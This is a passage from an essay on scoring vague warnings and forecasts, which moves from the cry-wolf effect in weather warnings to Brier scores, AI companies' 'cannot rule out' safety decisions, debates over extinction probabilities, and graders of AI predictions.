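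A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States in 2016 for *Cry Wolf Effect?*. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to have acted. But about 30% of the respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, and the average ratio was close to 90%. An effect may be harder to detect where nearly everyone is used to false alarms.

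Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered trust in the National Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less inclined to respond to future warnings. A service that withholds warnings to protect its credibility may therefore still lose trust when it misses a tornado. According to Mackie, people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond to the next warning as before.

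False alarms probably weaken responses to later warnings in some places, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. A grader can allow for it by adding to C the expected harm from lost attention, which raises the action threshold. If each false alarm at the bank did another $100,000 of harm by making managers less attentive, the threshold would rise from 2% to about 3%, and the head of security's warning would only narrowly pass or fail it.

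### Stating a low probability

Someone who warns about rare dangers can be specific, even though some false alarms are unavoidable. The head of security can write that there is a 3% chance of a failure costing at least $10 million this year, and that the backup is worth buying if the chance is above 2%. If no failure happens, the 3% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0009, compared with 0.25 for a "could" that the grader reads as 50%. A penalty for vagueness therefore encourages people to add a number to their warnings, whereas they would have a reason to say nothing if false alarms carried a large penalty.

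Giving a number is also risky. If the computers do fail, the 3% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.94, and colleagues may remember only that the head of security called a failure unlikely, so saying "could" would have been safer. Scoring anyone who stays silent as if they had forecast the base rate reduces this problem. With a base rate of 1%, an employee who said nothing gets a slightly worse score of 0.98 for the same failure.

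An official who wants residents to leave before a flood may also worry that "3%" sounds too small to act on. But Taggart and colleagues cite an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which false alarms reduced trust in weather forecasts only moderately, while adding a clearly explained probability had a stronger positive effect. Lim and colleagues note that the experiment concerned winter weather, so the result may not carry over to rare disasters. Stating the action threshold next to the probability should help in either case, because residents would then know that 3% is high enough to justify leaving.

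Some people who notice a danger have no idea how likely it is. An engineer who finds a crack in a bridge should report it at once, and a rule that required a probability first could cause deaths by delaying the report. The penalty for vagueness should apply to the people who assess the report and decide whether to warn the public, after they have had time to inspect the bridge.

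## Whether warnings about AI can be scored

A bank can look up how often other banks' computers have failed, but there is no such record of AI destroying cities, so it's less clear that a warning such as "AI could cause a catastrophe" can be scored. Reassurances such as "progress could stall" raise the same doubt, since they also seem right whatever happens.

How far a grader can get depends on what sort of claim it is:

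| Kind of claim | Warning | Reassurance | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | "This model could help a novice make a bioweapon" | "This model can't carry out a cyberattack alone" | A good enough test today |
| Dated forecast | "AI will cause a billion-dollar accident by December 2027" | "No model will pass this benchmark by December 2027" | The deadline |
| Open-ended | "AI could cause human extinction" | "Progress could stall" | Nothing, as worded |

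Some warnings combine a dated prediction with a claim about what could happen. In 2025 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote that AI capabilities that "could cause a very serious incident", with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, seemed likely to arrive that year. Taylor marked this "likely false" in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review that grades such statements, because there was no strong sign that it was true. But Brundage had put a date on the capability, not on the incident, so a year without a disaster doesn't refute the claim, and checking it would require testing the models. Anthropic had tested one in May of that year and said that it couldn't rule out a danger of this sort.

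### "Cannot rule out" in safety decisions

Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that can significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also requires them if the company hasn't determined that a model is far enough below that threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4, so it switched the safeguards on.

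One of the tests behind this decision was a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the groups had only 8 to 10 members. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. *Claude 4*, a primer on the model, reports that the plans scored an average of 25% without Claude and 63% with Opus 4, each give or take 13 points. That 2.53-fold improvement was below 2.8, the most Anthropic would accept without ASL-3, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule the danger out. A less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached only 1.70 and didn't get the extra safeguards.

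A ratio well below 2.8 would have counted toward clearing Opus 4, but the trial was probably too small to clear it convincingly. Within the two margins of error, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50% against 38%) or as high as 6.3 (76% against 12%). The ratio also depends heavily on how the people without Claude scored. If they had scored above 36%, even perfect plans from the other group would have kept the ratio below 2.8. Someone with a good plan would also still have to make the weapon. Ho and Berg, of the research institute Epoch AI, question more generally whether AI companies' biological tests measure the danger they are meant to.

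Anthropic responded with programs that block a narrow range of weapons-related answers, rewards for people who find ways around them, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. It had ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and said it might remove the ASL-3 safeguards if further testing showed they weren't needed. It doesn't seem to have published a final conclusion about Opus 4. In August 2025 it listed "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations" among the biological tests of the successor, Claude Opus 4.1, so by then it was testing for the next threshold.

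OpenAI made a similar decision about cybersecurity in February 2026. Its "High" threshold covers models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target (Machine Herald, 2026). OpenAI had forecast with an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that models would cross this threshold "in the near future", without giving a date. It then judged that GPT-5.2-Codex didn't reach the threshold. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had crossed it but could not "rule out the possibility that it may be capable enough". It added monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities.

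That sentence's three hedges make the earlier forecast impossible to grade, because even OpenAI wasn't sure that the event had happened. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful when he called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). Further testing could show that Altman's claim is false, but not that OpenAI was wrong to say "cannot rule out".

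A grader shouldn't convert these statements to probabilities using the 2007 Iran estimate, which defined "cannot rule out" as unlikely or remote. Anthropic had just seen a result near its limit, so a probability of 3% would badly misrepresent its view. The phrase describes what the tests failed to exclude, and an auditor with the data could check that on the day of the announcement. Unlike most uses of "could", it also has consequences for the company, which has to pay for safeguards that need extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions.

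A company's statement that it "cannot rule out" a danger is informative only if the company sometimes does rule the danger out, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4. A company whose tests were too weak to clear any model would use the phrase every time, and readers would learn nothing about the model. To make its judgment easier to score, a company could publish, before running a trial, the result that would clear the model. It could also state the probability that a larger trial, finished by a set date, will show that the model is over the threshold.

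### Can anyone justify a probability of extinction?

No trial or deadline can confirm that AI could cause human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Forecasters can't be scored if extinction happens, so a forecaster who cares only about their score should say 0%, whatever they believe. A proper scoring rule doesn't fix this, because it requires someone to record the outcome either way.

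*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should disregard estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction. Insurers can base a probability on past accidents, but no past event is much like extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have watched thousands of small ones hit and understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, which varies enormously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

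A good track record could give people a reason to trust one forecaster over another, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can't use track records to tell who exaggerates rare dangers. In their thought experiment, forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and F and G forecast different events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score, and they conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

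The arithmetic is right, but most of the trillion comes from giving F and G different questions. The number of forecasts needed is roughly

2.7 × (variance of the difference between their scores) / (average difference)².

The average difference between the two forecasters' scores is 0.01³/3, or about 0.0000003, because they disagree only about events below 1%. If they answer different questions, luck makes the variance about 0.08, and the formula gives two trillion forecasts. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels, the variance falls to about 0.01⁴/3, and 80,000 forecasts are enough. If the grader asks only about events below 1%, about 800 will do. The grader can also do without F, because if someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, there is good reason to think the forecasts were too high.

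Graders can detect people who exaggerate rare dangers in general, at least with a few hundred suitable questions. It is much harder to show that a person's record on those questions predicts their accuracy about AI, and on this point Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument. In their example, a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announces that aliens will land within a year. That record is no reason to believe the announcement, because forecasting elections is too different from forecasting an alien landing.

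They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the error is. Their other reason is weaker. They say a forecaster with a wide range has an incentive to report the higher end, because the log score penalizes underestimates of rare events so heavily. But someone who gives equal weight to 1% and one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is also the right number for calculating expected losses.

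The tournament tried to avoid the long wait for outcomes by rewarding people for predicting each other's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor object that participants in a future tournament could start from the medians already published, so the estimates would converge without anyone learning anything about AI.

Their deeper concern is political. A government that stops companies from releasing open models because of a 3% risk owes those companies an explanation, and they think an expert guess of 3% is a weak one. They recommend policies that would help across a wide range of risks and reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). A commenter on the essay objected that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would raise it.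 The claim that they are "likely" to do so is also a probability claim, and it gives no number or date.

### The case for stating a number anyway

A government that takes no precautions against AI has tacitly judged the probability of extinction to be below the threshold at which it would act. That threshold is very low for a loss this large, so the difference between 3% and one in a million matters a great deal. A warning that AI "could" cause extinction is consistent with either probability.

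Numbers also let people find contradictions. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million, and the chance of an AI-run cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid for a day at 1%. They also say that such an attack would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These numbers can't all be right, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times their first estimate. If they had said only that extinction "might" happen, that an attack "could" happen and that an attack "would be worrying", nobody could have spotted the contradiction.

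Giving probabilities can also help two people find a disagreement that they can check later. Suppose Ann puts extinction at one in 50,000 and the grid attack within five years at 1%, while Ben puts them at 10% and 80%. Nobody will score their forecasts of extinction, but in five years they will know whether there was an attack. If there wasn't, Ben's Brier score on that question is 0.64 and Ann's is 0.0001. That wouldn't prove Ann right about extinction, but Ben would have to explain why his view of AI led him to give such a high probability to an attack that didn't happen.

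These arguments support stating a number together with the reasoning behind it, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want from forecasters. They don't show that a minister should treat 3% as a measurement.

### What near-term forecasts show about long-term ones

The 2022 tournament included short-term questions partly to find out whether the people who got them right had a particular view of the long term. It had 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had outcomes, and the institute reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

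| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95, and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84. Someone who wrote only that AI "could" win gold by the deadline would have scored 0.25 if the grader read "could" as 50%.

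Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The average individual forecaster did worse than a simple program that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

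The institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks. This result supports neither side. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and 38 questions on several subjects may be too few to separate good judges of AI from lucky ones. The questions also tested only part of the argument for extinction. A person who underestimated AI's mathematics scores has some reason to expect powerful systems sooner, but those scores don't show whether people will be able to control such systems.

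More outcomes will be known in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Naming a judge makes it possible to score forecasts about an event that has no agreed definition, but forecasters then have to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as progress in AI.

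AI systems can now supply forecasts much more cheaply. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly this success fades on other kinds, such as conditional questions about how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Questions about extinction are even further from those on which any human or AI forecaster has a track record.

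### How graders have treated vague AI predictions

AI forecasts that give a date are easier to score, and several people have graded large batches of them. Their results depend a good deal on how they handled hedges and chose which forecasts to grade.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, separates formal predictions from informal ones. Todd, who writes about AI, had given numbers and ranges to a forecasting panel in 2025. Three of these forecasts fell within Todd's stated range or seemed on course to, and two were much too low. In one of those two, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. Todd gives only a rough count for the looser statements in an earlier article, with about three on track and three or four too slow.

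Even so, a "might" claim gets some credit. Todd had written that the next leap after 2026 "might take us into beyond-human-level problem solving", and comments that AI is arguably there already in mathematics. Todd had also given a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class by December 2027, but reports that AI seems to have done so in September 2026 and calls the 7% "woefully off". If the solution holds, the 7% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.86, even though the "might" claim, which was also about superhuman mathematics, already looks like foresight.

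The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, excludes vague claims. Each prediction has to name an event, a threshold and a deadline of about a year, and the wording stays fixed afterwards. Of 69 predictions graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Predictions that come true late count as misses. In 2018, for example, the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. It counted as a miss in 2019, although chips were central to US export controls by 2022.

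The "partial" grade lets some vagueness back in because it gives credit to predictions that failed one of their own conditions but pointed in the right direction. For the ten predictions made in 2025, the success rate is 20% counting only full hits and 45% counting partial hits as half a point. The forecasters grade themselves, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the partials. They also give no probabilities, so the overall hit rate of 48% is hard to judge. Getting 33 hits would be superb if the events had a 20% chance on average, since an accurate forecaster would then expect 14, but rather poor if they had a 60% chance.

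Taylor grades a selection of public statements and mostly ignores hedges. Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025, and Taylor marks this "mostly false". Another forecast gave a 60% chance that a particular series of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Taylor marks it "false", the same grade a forecast of 100% would get, although its Brier score would be 0.36 rather than 1.

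Taylor found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, while Todd found that almost everyone underestimated it. The difference probably comes more from the choice of claims than from the grading. Todd looked mainly at surveys and panels, where everyone answers the same questions. Taylor collected notable statements and points out that people who make notable near-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI.

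A grader can reduce this problem by scoring everything one person has written. In 2026 the GitHub user davegoldblatt published a dataset of 2,218 claims from 474 posts by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models. Claude and ChatGPT extracted and graded the claims. The title of *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* gives the result for the claims that the models could check. His claims about specific technical faults did best, and his predictions of a market collapse did much worse.

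No person verified the grades. In a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage, davegoldblatt acknowledged that it is circular to have language models judge claims about language models, and offered no solution except inviting people to check the data. The two models agreed on the clearest groups of claims but not on borderline ones. Such disagreement is common. The fact-checking company Lenz found that pairs of leading models chose the same verdict on only 53–75% of claims, and the 75% came from comparing one model with web search to the same model without it.

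The count is also questionable because the dataset grades each claim separately, so a writer can collect many correct marks by repeating that language models make mistakes. Commenters complained that Marcus uses such safe claims to support larger ones that nobody can refute. One suggested grading chains of claims, so that a true statement would count for less when the writer used it to support a false conclusion. That would be fairer, but the grader would have to decide what each statement was meant to support.

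### Inverting a prediction

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, used a simpler check on seven predictions that Marcus had made for 2024 and considered correct. Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which version described the year better. For example, Marcus had predicted 7 to 10 models at the level of GPT-4, and the opposite is "fewer than 7 or more than 10". Habryka counted more than 20, so the opposite fits better.

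The test is more revealing on a vaguer prediction. Marcus had also written that 2024 would bring no massive advance, adding in parentheses "no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5". The opposite is that it would bring one. OpenAI released no GPT-5 that year, which supports the original prediction. But it did introduce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and did far better at mathematics and programming than earlier models. Habryka therefore marked the prediction false. Marcus objected that his explicit yardstick was GPT-5, which hadn't appeared.

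Both versions are consistent with what happened that year, because the sentence contains two predictions. "No GPT-5" was clear and came true. "No massive advance" had no agreed measure, and most people who saw the new models' results would probably have called it wrong. A grader who accepts the words in parentheses as the criteria for the outcome should give Marcus the point, which would raise Habryka's total from 3.25 out of 7 to 4.25. The test showed which words the two men were arguing about, though it didn't settle the dispute.

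To score a "could" claim, the grader has to invert the event and keep the word "could", so "progress could stall" is compared with "progress could continue". The strict opposite, "progress can't stall", is a bold claim that almost nobody makes, and the original would beat it too easily for the comparison to be useful. "Progress could stall" and "progress could continue" both fit a year of rapid progress or a year with none. Likewise, "AI could cause a catastrophe" and "AI could turn out to be safe" both fit either outcome. If a speaker instead gives a 10% chance of an AI accident killing at least 100 people by the end of 2027, the inverted forecast gives it a 90% chance, and the two forecasts get very different scores whether or not the accident happens.
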